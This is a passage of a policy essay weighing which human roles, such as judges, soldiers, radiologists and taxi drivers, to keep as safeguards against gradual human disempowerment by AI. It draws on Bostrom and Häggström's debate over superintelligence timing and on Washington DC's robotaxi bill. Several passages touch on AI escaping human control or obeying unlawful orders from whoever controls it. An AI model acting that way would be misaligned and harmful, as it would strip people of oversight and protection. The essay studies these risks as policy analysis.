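**A taxi driver** who refuses to drive changes nothing alone, so drivers' power lies in unions and strikes. Passengers can often take a bus or their own car during a strike, and strikes will matter less as robotaxis spread. Driving skills are easy to rebuild as long as most adults can drive. Many other workers have the same kind of bargaining power, so losing the first few thousand driving jobs takes away little of workers' total power. The strongest reason to keep some drivers is that many robotaxis can fail at once. When Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market in November 2026, passengers could still call an Uber. A city could protect itself against such a failure with several robotaxi companies and a reserve of human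 drivers, without keeping a person in every car.

**A radiologist** can refuse to clear a scan, which can save a patient's life but seldom restrains anyone in power. The skill takes many years to learn, and the Polish colonoscopy result is a reason to watch for its decline. Shared software is a bigger worry here than on the roads, because a robotaxi fault usually shows up quickly, while a screening fault could cause the same kind of cancer to be missed across a whole country for a year or two before the women affected developed symptoms. Radiology is one of many skilled jobs in medicine. This supports training enough radiologists to check the software and to work without it, but not having two of them read every scan.

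Judges and soldiers have the strongest claim to remain human. A judge can rule against the government, and military law in many countries requires soldiers to disobey a clearly unlawful order. Either refusal can decide whether a government stays within the law. Soldiers take months to train and judges take decades, but an army or court willing to refuse would be even harder to rebuild, since the people in power would have little reason to bring it back. Even if the software worked correctly, whoever controlled the machines could give all of them the same unlawful order and have them obey, and few people outside these two roles could stop it.

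Human judges can be biased, and soldiers have committed terrible crimes under orders. Some legal scholars want AI agents that refuse to break the law, and these might behave better than frightened young conscripts. But they would protect people from their own government only if the government couldn't change the agents' instructions. Until someone can guarantee that, the case for human control covers judging cases and deciding to use force, but not the other work of courts and armies, such as searching old cases or delivering supplies.

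## Weighing the losses against the safeguard

A country has more reason to keep human judges and soldiers than human taxi drivers, but that doesn't settle how many lives it should give up to keep any of them. A simple rule is to measure the deaths from a delay and the possible loss of influence in the same units, though this rule is easy to misuse.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a refusal costs C lives and guards against a loss as bad as N deaths. If it lowers the probability of that loss by an amount d, it saves d × N lives on average. It is therefore worth its cost only if:

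d > C ÷ N

The break-even probability is C, the number of lives lost to the delay, divided by N, the number of lives the safeguard is meant to protect. By the delay formula, a national ban on driverless cars lasting seven and a half years would lead to about 200,000 additional deaths, at roughly 27,000 a year. If the ban is meant to prevent the death of all eight billion people, it breaks even when it lowers the chance of that by 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points.

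Delaying a local fleet of 800 self-driving cars by two years would lead to perhaps two additional deaths. To save as many lives on average as it loses, the refusal would need to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by only 1 in 4 billion, which is even less than a wider refusal would need.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) does the same calculation for the release of a new AI model and finds that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss. Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven outweighs any earthly loss, has the same structure, and decision theorists still disagree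 about when such calculations are valid.

Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. With that many lives at stake, a refusal that leads to 200,000 deaths breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 50 billion. Nobody can tell whether a taxi rule changes the chance by that much, or even whether it raises or lowers it. The test can't separate good refusals from bad ones if every refusal passes it.

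### Three corrections

Treating disempowerment as death is a mistake, because people still live well in the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone. If losing influence is a tenth as bad as dying, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 4,000. That fraction is a guess, and some people would put it much higher, since permanent servitude could be worse than death and would also harm people not yet born.

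Resistance could also increase the danger. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire, and several apply to job protections too. The work may move to less scrupulous companies or countries. An exemption for national security may push AI towards military uses. Rules may add cost and paperwork without reducing risk. People who see a pointless refusal may be less willing to support a useful one later, and a city that uses its political energy on taxis may have less left for courts. Suppose a refusal has a 60% chance of lowering the danger by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the danger by only a fifth of that amount, so the amount must be five times as large to offset the same losses as a refusal that is certain to lower the danger.

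The rule also leaves out how much a single role matters. Expressing the required reduction as a share of the total risk of disempowerment helps to judge that. The last column below assumes this risk is 10% if nobody resists automation. The last row assumes that an American ban protects only the influence of the 340 million people who live in the United States.

| Assumptions, each added to the one above | Break-even reduction in the chance | Share of a 10% danger |
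|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth would die | 1 in 40,000 | 0.025% |
| The loss is a tenth as bad as death | 1 in 4,000 | 0.25% |
| The refusal has a 40% chance of backfiring | 1 in 800 | 1.25% |
| Only Americans' influence is at stake | 1 in 34 | 29% |

To justify its losses after all the corrections, the ban on driverless cars would have to remove more than a quarter of the danger to Americans' influence. That is very hard to believe, because driving does poorly on the five questions about what a role protects. For someone who thinks disempowerment is as bad as death, the ban would have to remove only about 3% of the danger, which is harder to rule out.

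The same calculation favours human judges. If keeping them led to 1,000 American deaths, an illustrative figure, they would have to prevent about 0.15% of the danger to justify that loss. That is easy to believe, because judges can rule against the government. The corrections are guesses, but even large changes to them would not close the gap between the two roles.

### One job and all the jobs

Expressing a role's effect as a share of the danger assumes that the danger can be divided among roles, which may not be true. The marginal effect of automating each job, given everything else that has happened, can be close to zero even when the total effect of automating all of them is enormous.

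Suppose there are 100 kinds of job, and people keep their influence as long as at least 30 of them still need people. Automating the first 70 leaves that influence intact, but automating the 71st ends it, even though the 71st looks just like the others. A council that judges each case separately will correctly approve the first 70 and will probably approve the 71st as well. A government that considers only the total might ban all automation, including the 70 harmless cases. If each refusal leads to 2,000 deaths, refusing everything leads to 200,000, while keeping 30 kinds of job human leads to 60,000 and protects people's influence just as well.

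Nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be at any of the 100 jobs, each job has a 1% chance of being decisive and so accounts for 1% of the total danger. That is a better starting estimate than zero, which people tend to assume when they consider jobs one at a time. The shares can then be adjusted, since a human judge probably provides more protection than a human driver. A country that wants to keep some roles human should choose those that give the most protection for each life lost by not automating them.

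Häggström describes a similar problem with AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of advanced AI. Häggström warns that such a limit has to apply to the whole series of releases rather than to each one separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them.

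Häggström's 2% is visible in each decision if anyone can measure it, but the harm from automating one job may not be visible until many others have been automated. Deciding what to automate therefore requires a running count of which roles still depend on people, which no city council can keep by itself.

### When waiting is worth more

A refusal can also give people time to learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. It shows that waiting is worth more when a step can't be undone and better knowledge is on its way. Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

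In an invented example, a country could close its radiology training and let software read every scan. This would save 10 lives over the next five years. After that, there is an 80% chance that the software keeps working and saves another 100 lives, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that causes 200 deaths because no trained readers are left.

A planner who ignores the chance to learn expects to save 10 + 80 − 40 = 50 lives by acting now and 40 by acting in five years, so the planner acts now. But if five years of testing would reveal any fault, the country can wait and go ahead only if the software is sound. This saves 0.8 × 100 = 80 lives on average, 30 more than acting now. The quasi-option value is 40 lives, the difference between waiting with the new knowledge (80) and waiting without it (40).

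A country can still be right to take an irreversible step. If acting now would save more than 40 lives in the first five years, it should go ahead despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) because critics had confused the value of the information gained by waiting with the overall case for waiting. Robotaxis offer a large early benefit, and the option value of keeping them out is small because a city can withdraw the cars. The option value of waiting is much larger for a step that would end the training of judges.

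Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, the technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

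Their example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen and assumes that, if it does, it would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times the value of its output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower for the better technology because, in their model, a more capable technology also does more damage if it goes wrong.

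Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes, and that industries may adopt it in the wrong order. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't change the order. A government can do better by letting low-risk industries adopt freely and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. For roles now held by humans, that would mean allowing robotaxis early and automating courts and armies last.

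The result depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge about the danger arrives with time, regardless of how much people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but may also cause damage of 3 in each. Without learning, a government should adopt it only if the chance of damage is below a third. If full use in the first period reveals whether the technology causes damage, the government can then stop, and it cares about both periods equally, it should adopt whenever the chance is below a half. At 40%, it loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains 0.6 on average in the second.

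In Gans's model, a government that can't reverse its decision should be more cautious, but some early adoption may still be best. With a 35% chance of damage and otherwise the same numbers, the best first step is to adopt the technology in a little under half of the places that could use it.

Fisher and Hanemann think the damage from developing land is usually discovered through separate research, and that learning only by doing, as in drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil, is rarer. Robotaxis are closer to the oil example, since Waymo's crash record came from driving. People's loss of influence fits neither model well. In both models, a quiet period is good news. But if people keep their influence until the 71st job is automated, we learn little from the calm after the first 40 about what happens at 80. Waiting is worth something only if the country uses the time to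 look for warning signs, such as a falling share of income going to workers, or governments that take less notice of strikes.

### Bostrom's case against delay

The strongest argument that delay kills is in Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, preventing most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. Opponents have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, because people will also die if nothing changes.

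His first model is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

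The later models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but about 2.5% of people die of other causes in the meantime. With p as the initial risk, r as the rate at which it falls, m₀ as the present death rate and m₁ as the death rate after a successful launch, the best wait in years is:

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

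Where the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum with tables of results. For safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, they include these:

| Initial risk that everyone dies | Best wait | If people value each later year 3% less | If, in addition, life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
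| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

The risk at launch can still be high after a short wait. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the formula leads to a launch when the chance that everyone dies is still about 19%. The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by only 1% a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once, but discounting changes it to a 29-year wait. Bostrom himself tells forum readers not to fixate on the numbers.

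A more detailed model supports Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers can learn more once they have the finished system to test, so safety work should progress fastest just after that point. A person who rejects the 97% figure could still accept that a late pause does more good than an early one.

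Bostrom limits the analysis to people now alive and says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did much to establish. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* calls the stated limit a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while readers act on it. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival would accept higher risks.

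Häggström also thinks the calculations misrepresent the preferences of the people they do include. He argues that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of everyone's death in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, because they care about their children and humanity's survival as well as how long they themselves live. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but argues that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels out old people's concern for their grandchildren.

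Other critics start from a footnote in which Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model implies that killing 97% of people for certain would be acceptable if it gave the remaining 3% very long lives, a conclusion almost everyone would find monstrous. Defenders can reply that the model only compares life expectancies, and that killing people differs from letting a risky technology go ahead. That is fair, but it means life expectancy can't decide the matter alone.

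Bostrom's argument is relevant to ordinary resistance because he thinks taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would probably slow AI a little. At 170,000 deaths a day, a law that delayed superintelligence by one hour would lead to about 7,000 deaths. But nobody can tell whether a taxi rule delays superintelligence by an hour, a second or not at all. The 7,000 figure has the same flaw as the 1 in 40,000 figure, since an enormous number makes a tiny and unknowable effect look decisive. Either side can argue this way, so an argument about a particular job should rest on effects that someone can at least roughly estimate.

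### What the sums leave out

The total number of lives lost doesn't show who loses them. A long ban on driverless cars would give everybody else a safeguard while 200,000 people died, most of whom would have had no say in the ban. Automation also affects people unevenly, because passengers and companies gain while drivers lose their income. Bostrom accepts that the best timing differs between people, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed, but the same principle could favour drivers who can't pay their rent.

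Häggström also raises the issue of consent. In his example, a taxi driver reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. The driver at least asks, whereas AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people Häggström thinks they are putting at risk.

If everyone's consent were required, any one person could veto a project, and no large project would ever go ahead. If people can't opt out, calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

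By that standard, Minneapolis did fairly well, since elected officials decided the matter after a public hearing. Pedestrians there haven't agreed to share the road with either Waymo or drunk drivers. Gradual disempowerment is harder to put to a vote, because it involves no single decision for voters to accept or reject. A country could vote on which roles must stay human, but it would have to do so while those roles still gave voters some power.

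Some people also believe that humans owe it to one another to make certain decisions themselves. On this view, a defendant facing prison deserves a judge who knows what losing one's freedom would mean, who can be moved by an argument or an apology, and who has to answer for the sentence. Software would not give the defendant this even if it reached the right verdict more often. The claim would hold even if human judges did nothing to restrain the government, because it doesn't depend on any effect on political influence.

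Supporters of this view should admit that if software convicted half as many innocent people as human judges do, keeping the judges would send some innocent people to prison for the sake of a principle. Many of them would surely have preferred the software. The view is most persuasive for decisions that involve judging a person, such as how much mercy to show, and less so for questions of fact, such as whose fingerprints were on the door. It gives little reason to keep human taxi drivers, because they don't judge their passengers.

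## Keeping the safeguard without the losses

A country can keep human judges and still let software drive its taxis, and a similar division is sometimes possible within a single job. Separability means that people can automate a task and still get the protection that the human role gave them from another source. This depends on what the protection was. If drivers matter because they can bargain, the replacement has to give somebody bargaining power. Where radiologists matter because they could take over from faulty software, some people must still be able to read a scan.

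### The Washington bill

Washington, DC considered several such replacements in one bill. City law allowed companies to test self-driving cars only with a person on board. In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the city council's transport committee, introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026), which would have opened the way to commercial robotaxis. Waymo backed it. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that industry witnesses at a July hearing objected to the bill's mileage tax, cap on fleets and ban on paid rides until 2028. Unions and drivers worried about the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers.

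Allen published a revised bill on 10 November, and Rogers (2026) lists the changes in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*. Rogers campaigns for robotaxis and once led policy campaigns at Waymo, according to *The push for driverless DC*, but Waymo would have disliked several of the new terms.

| | May bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cars allowed | 200 per operator until the regulator approved an expansion plan | 200 per operator and 800 citywide until the council passed a new law |
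| Fees to launch 200 cars | $6 million | $165,000 |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Local testing | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
| If the regulator was late | A written explanation and a longer permit | Automatic approval |
| Drivers' share of the fund, after running costs | Half | A quarter for three years, then nothing |
| Bargaining rights | None | Rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain the cars or chargers |

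The committee killed the bill two days later, as Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. In October, according to *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, had called rushing the bill "irresponsible" because she expected AI to displace workers. Other cities will face the same choices, and it would help them to know which parts of the bill would have protected people and which would only have caused delay.

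### Caps and staged permits

A cap on the number of self-driving cars limits the damage if they turn out to be dangerous, and it keeps enough human drivers at work for the city to fall back on. It also leads to crashes that more self-driving cars would have avoided. A staged permit reduces the number of these crashes by raising the cap as evidence accumulates that the cars are safe.

A first stage of 200 cars, each driving 69,000 miles, would cover 13.8 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have about 52 injury crashes over that distance by Waymo's benchmark, and cars as safe as Waymo's would have about nine. A year would therefore be enough to tell a good operator from a mediocre one, if the city knew the mileage. The May bill required operators to report it every quarter and the city to publish it, which is close to what the IIHS researchers want everywhere.

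Neither version tied the cap to this evidence. The expansion plan in the May bill covered parking, empty driving and fair service across the city, but not crashes. In November Allen removed that route to expansion. Waymo could have driven for five years without injuring anyone and still been limited to 200 cars. San Francisco, a slightly larger city, already has more than 1,200. Keeping Washington 400 cars below that number would lead to five or six more serious-injury crashes a year if every robotaxi mile replaced a human one, or about two under the most cautious assumptions used earlier.

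The limit on each operator has a better justification. Uber had complained that the May bill could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*, and fees of $6 million would have discouraged small rivals. With four operators of equal size, a software fault at one would stop only a quarter of the cars. But only Waymo has a public crash rate, so up to 600 of the 800 cars could have come from companies whose safety outsiders can't judge. A city could instead limit each operator's share of rides, and let companies grow within that limit once they had published their mileage and beaten the human benchmark.

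The testing requirement would have revealed little about crash risk, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering 75,000 miles without an injury crash. Local tests are better for finding out how the cars handle snow, motorcades and fire engines, so a requirement to test through a winter would be more useful than a mileage total.

Much of the remaining wait had no safety purpose. The law couldn't take effect until a city budget covered its costs and Congress had reviewed it for 30 days. The transport department then had 225 days to open applications for commercial service. Rogers therefore thought paid service would be unlikely before 2028. Each year of delay leads to between four and 11 additional serious-injury crashes for a fleet that would reach 800 cars.

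The council had good reason to doubt that the department would meet a deadline. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), the council asked the department (DDOT) in 2020 for a report within two years on deploying the cars safely, and the report came in April 2026. The report (DDOT, 2026) made no specific policy recommendations.

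Automatic approval would have put pressure on DDOT, but it could also let in an unsafe operator because reviewers were overworked, as could the Cicero Institute's 90-day rule for medical AI. The danger was smaller in Washington because the operator could run only 200 cars and DDOT could order it to stop immediately if it posed an imminent threat. An automatic permit for 20 cars would have kept most of the pressure on DDOT while allowing a tenth as many cars on the road.

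Disabled passengers had much to lose from the wait. About 17,000 Washington residents have a vision disability, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026). Rideshare drivers refuse guide dogs so often that some owners think they won't get another. But only 49% of blind people who had used a self-driving car found it fully accessible, and one complained of being dropped "nowhere near my actual destination". The foundation asked the council to encourage the service and require accessibility from the start.

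A law can require companies to provide accessible service without requiring a human driver. The revised bill required operators to start adding wheelchair-accessible cars by 2032, or sooner if such a car entered service elsewhere, and to make them 20% of their fleets by 2034. Until then, many wheelchair users would still have needed services with human drivers.

### Bargaining rights, taxes and ownership

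Rideshare drivers are mostly independent contractors, who generally have no right to bargain collectively under American federal law. Giving them that right adds little to the cost of a robotaxi ride, because it doesn't require a human operator in the car. But the right helps drivers only while companies need them. Washington's drivers would have bargained with companies such as Uber and Lyft, which could have withstood a strike if enough robotaxis were available to carry their passengers.

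With 800 robotaxis, the drivers would have kept most of their leverage. A Waymo car completes about 126 trips a week, which would take a driver 52 hours at the Twin Cities' average pace, so the fleet would do the work of about 1,050 full-time drivers. Uber points to data suggesting that each car displaces about four drivers, according to the Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill* (2026). Both figures can be right if many drivers work part-time. By either estimate, the companies would still need most of the city's drivers. The cap therefore had some benefit that crash counts leave out, because it would have kept the drivers' bargaining right useful.

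Drivers' pay may fall well before companies can do without them. Gridwise, which offers an app that drivers use to track their earnings, found that hourly pay rose about 1.8% nationally in the last quarter of 2025 but fell 3.7% in Los Angeles and 1.7% in San Francisco, according to the Star-Telegram. Other local changes could explain part of the gap.

The revised bill also covered contractors who repair the cars or maintain their chargers. These workers would be few, but a fleet soon stops without charging and repairs, so they might have more leverage over Waymo than thousands of drivers. But they might use that leverage only for themselves, and they would lose it if companies automated the depots.

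Unions disagreed about whether anything could make up for lost driving jobs. The IAM Union (2026), which represents machinists and tens of thousands of rideshare drivers, opposed the May bill "as written" and asked for strong guardrails. It had already helped win union representation for the Massachusetts drivers. The Teamsters (2026) called on the council to reject the bill, saying its guardrails failed to protect workers. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reported that their spokesperson had promised to fight any "dangerous" bill without a human-operator requirement. Allen added bargaining rights after these statements. That change might have satisfied the IAM, but not a union that insists on a human operator.

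Money is easier to transfer than bargaining power, but the revised bill would transfer very little to drivers. At 7.5 cents a mile, 800 cars would pay about $4.1 million a year. At most a quarter of that, about $1 million a year, would go to retraining drivers. Over three years, that is about $3,000 for each of the 1,050 full-time jobs. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, adequate help is about $20,000 per displaced worker. Giving drivers all the revenue from the May bill's 15-cent fee for three years would have raised about $24,000 per job. The fee would have cost the operator about $10,000 per car each year, compared with at least $45,000 for a monitor.

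The Foundation for American Innovation wanted the retraining money to go to public transport or lower fares instead. The foundation may be right to doubt retraining, but that doubt is also a reason to pay drivers cash and let them decide how to use it.

Owning permits could give drivers a longer-lasting income. A cap makes each permit valuable by limiting competition, yet the revised bill would have charged operators only $750 per car. The city could instead give the permits to existing drivers, who would lease them to operators. But permits can lose their value. The price of New York's taxi medallions, a similar kind of permit, passed $1 million around 2014 and then collapsed, ruining drivers who had borrowed to buy them. Drivers who needed cash might also sell their permits early. Taxes and permits replace income, but people who live on them depend on a government that could change the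 terms.

### A person beside the machine

Automation that assists people can preserve their skills and leave the decision to a human while still saving work, as it did when used to sort scans in Sweden. It takes up the person's time, and it fails when they stop checking, because they earn the same wage but no longer provide the protection.

People assigned to oversee an automated system sometimes check almost nothing. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at a phone. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off more than 300,000 denials of payment over two months after a computer flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

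Even a monitor who prevented every remaining crash in a Waymo would be poor value, avoiding harm worth about $4,000 per car each year by the government values used earlier. In a new operator's car that crashed as often as human drivers do, the same monitor would avoid about $47,000 of harm a year, roughly the cheapest monitor's wage. Real monitors miss some crashes, so even there the benefit may not cover the wage. A temporary monitor makes most sense while an operator's record is unknown. A similar reason justifies having doctors in Utah review each chatbot renewal, provided that the state uses their findings to decide when to end the reviews.

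Legislators often leave the person's duties vague. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, cites a 2025 Virginia law that calls only for "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Under some recent American bills, a company no longer has to disclose that it used AI if a person reviews the document, so even a cursory review can become what Khan calls an "escape clause". Khan also cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for workers who take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong.

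Stronger rules try to keep the person's judgement independent. A 2026 California bill on hiring, firing and promotion would make managers gather their own evidence instead of relying on an algorithm's recommendation. An earlier version of another bill, on critical infrastructure, barred performance targets that might pressure workers to accept a model's advice. Both ideas make the person's mistakes more likely to differ from the machine's.

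Employers can also measure whether a check works. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a hospital or insurer could insert known errors into the cases its staff review. If reviewers catch few of them, the employer needs to redesign the job or admit that the review isn't a safeguard.

### Reserves and practice

An institution can keep people able to take over without having them do the work every day. Suppose a screening programme gives a random tenth of its scans to two radiologists, who first read them without AI and then see the software's marks before they decide. No woman loses the AI's help, and the saving in reading work falls only from 44% to about 40%. The programme would also learn whether its radiologists were losing skill, which the colonoscopy studies leave uncertain. The arrangement fails if managers cancel the practice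 whenever the hospital is busy, or if nobody trains new radiologists.

A city could do something similar for transport by paying drivers to stay available for emergencies. Paying 1,000 drivers $2,000 a year each would cost $2 million, about half the fees on 800 cars under the revised bill. Reserve drivers would keep people moving when a fleet failed, but they would have little bargaining power because the city wouldn't need them on most days.

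### Automating some roles and keeping others

Automating driving but not judging keeps people able to refuse where it matters most, though courts would still make any mistakes that software would have avoided. The limit on automation has to apply to decisions rather than job titles, because a judge who signs whatever sentence the software drafts has in effect left the decision to the software.

An Illinois nursing bill that Khan describes lists tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. A list is harder to evade than a demand for "oversight", but it could also block software that becomes much better at one of the tasks. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving each entry an expiry date and asking for new evidence before renewing it. Entries for sentencing or the use of force should be permanent, because the protection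 there doesn't depend on the software's accuracy.

### Where separation fails

People have some protections only because others need their work. Poland's government negotiated with Solidarity partly because it needed people to run its shipyards and factories. If machines had run them, a legal right to strike would have given workers little power, and the government could have withdrawn it with little consequence. A fund or a bargaining law can't replace this power, because both rely on a government that still has reasons to honour them.

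Separating the safeguard from the losses also fails where a human check makes results worse. In the Kenyan trial, experts thought clinical officers were usually wrong to ignore the software's red alerts. Removing the officers' veto would probably help patients on average, but would leave them unprotected against the few unsafe alerts and any new fault. A clinic might get some of the improvement and keep some of the protection by asking a second clinician to confirm each decision to ignore an alert. If the second clinician usually agreed with the first, the clinic would have to choose between better average care and a human veto.

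A city can become dependent on a large operator whatever its rules are. If DDOT ordered an operator with 200 cars to stop, passengers could call an Uber. If the operator had 20,000 cars and most human drivers had left the trade, the same order would strand passengers across the city, so officials would hesitate to give it despite having the same legal power. To keep its powers usable, a city has to preserve alternatives such as buses, rival operators and reserve drivers while it still has them.

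### A decision table

In the table, a high benefit means there is good evidence that the machine avoids much more harm, or saves much more money, than the human benchmark. Machines that nobody has shown to be better are rated as low benefit. Structural value is high when the role does well on the five questions about what it protects.

| Benefit and structural value | Separable | Not separable |
|---|---|---|
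| High benefit, high value | Automate once the replacement safeguard works. Example: reading scans across a whole country, with radiologists who keep practising | Keep the person, count the cost and review it. Example: deciding guilt, if software convicted fewer innocent people |
| High benefit, low value | Automate and compensate. Example: taxi driving where the cars have a good record | Automate and accept the small loss. Example: the local knowledge of night-time taxi drivers |
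| Low benefit, high value | Allow the machine only with the safeguard. Example: counting votes by machine, with paper ballots and hand-counted samples | Keep the person. Example: deciding whether police may fire on a crowd |
| Low benefit, low value | Leave the choice to owners and customers. Example: self-checkout machines | Don't require the person by law. Example: the small talk of petrol station attendants |
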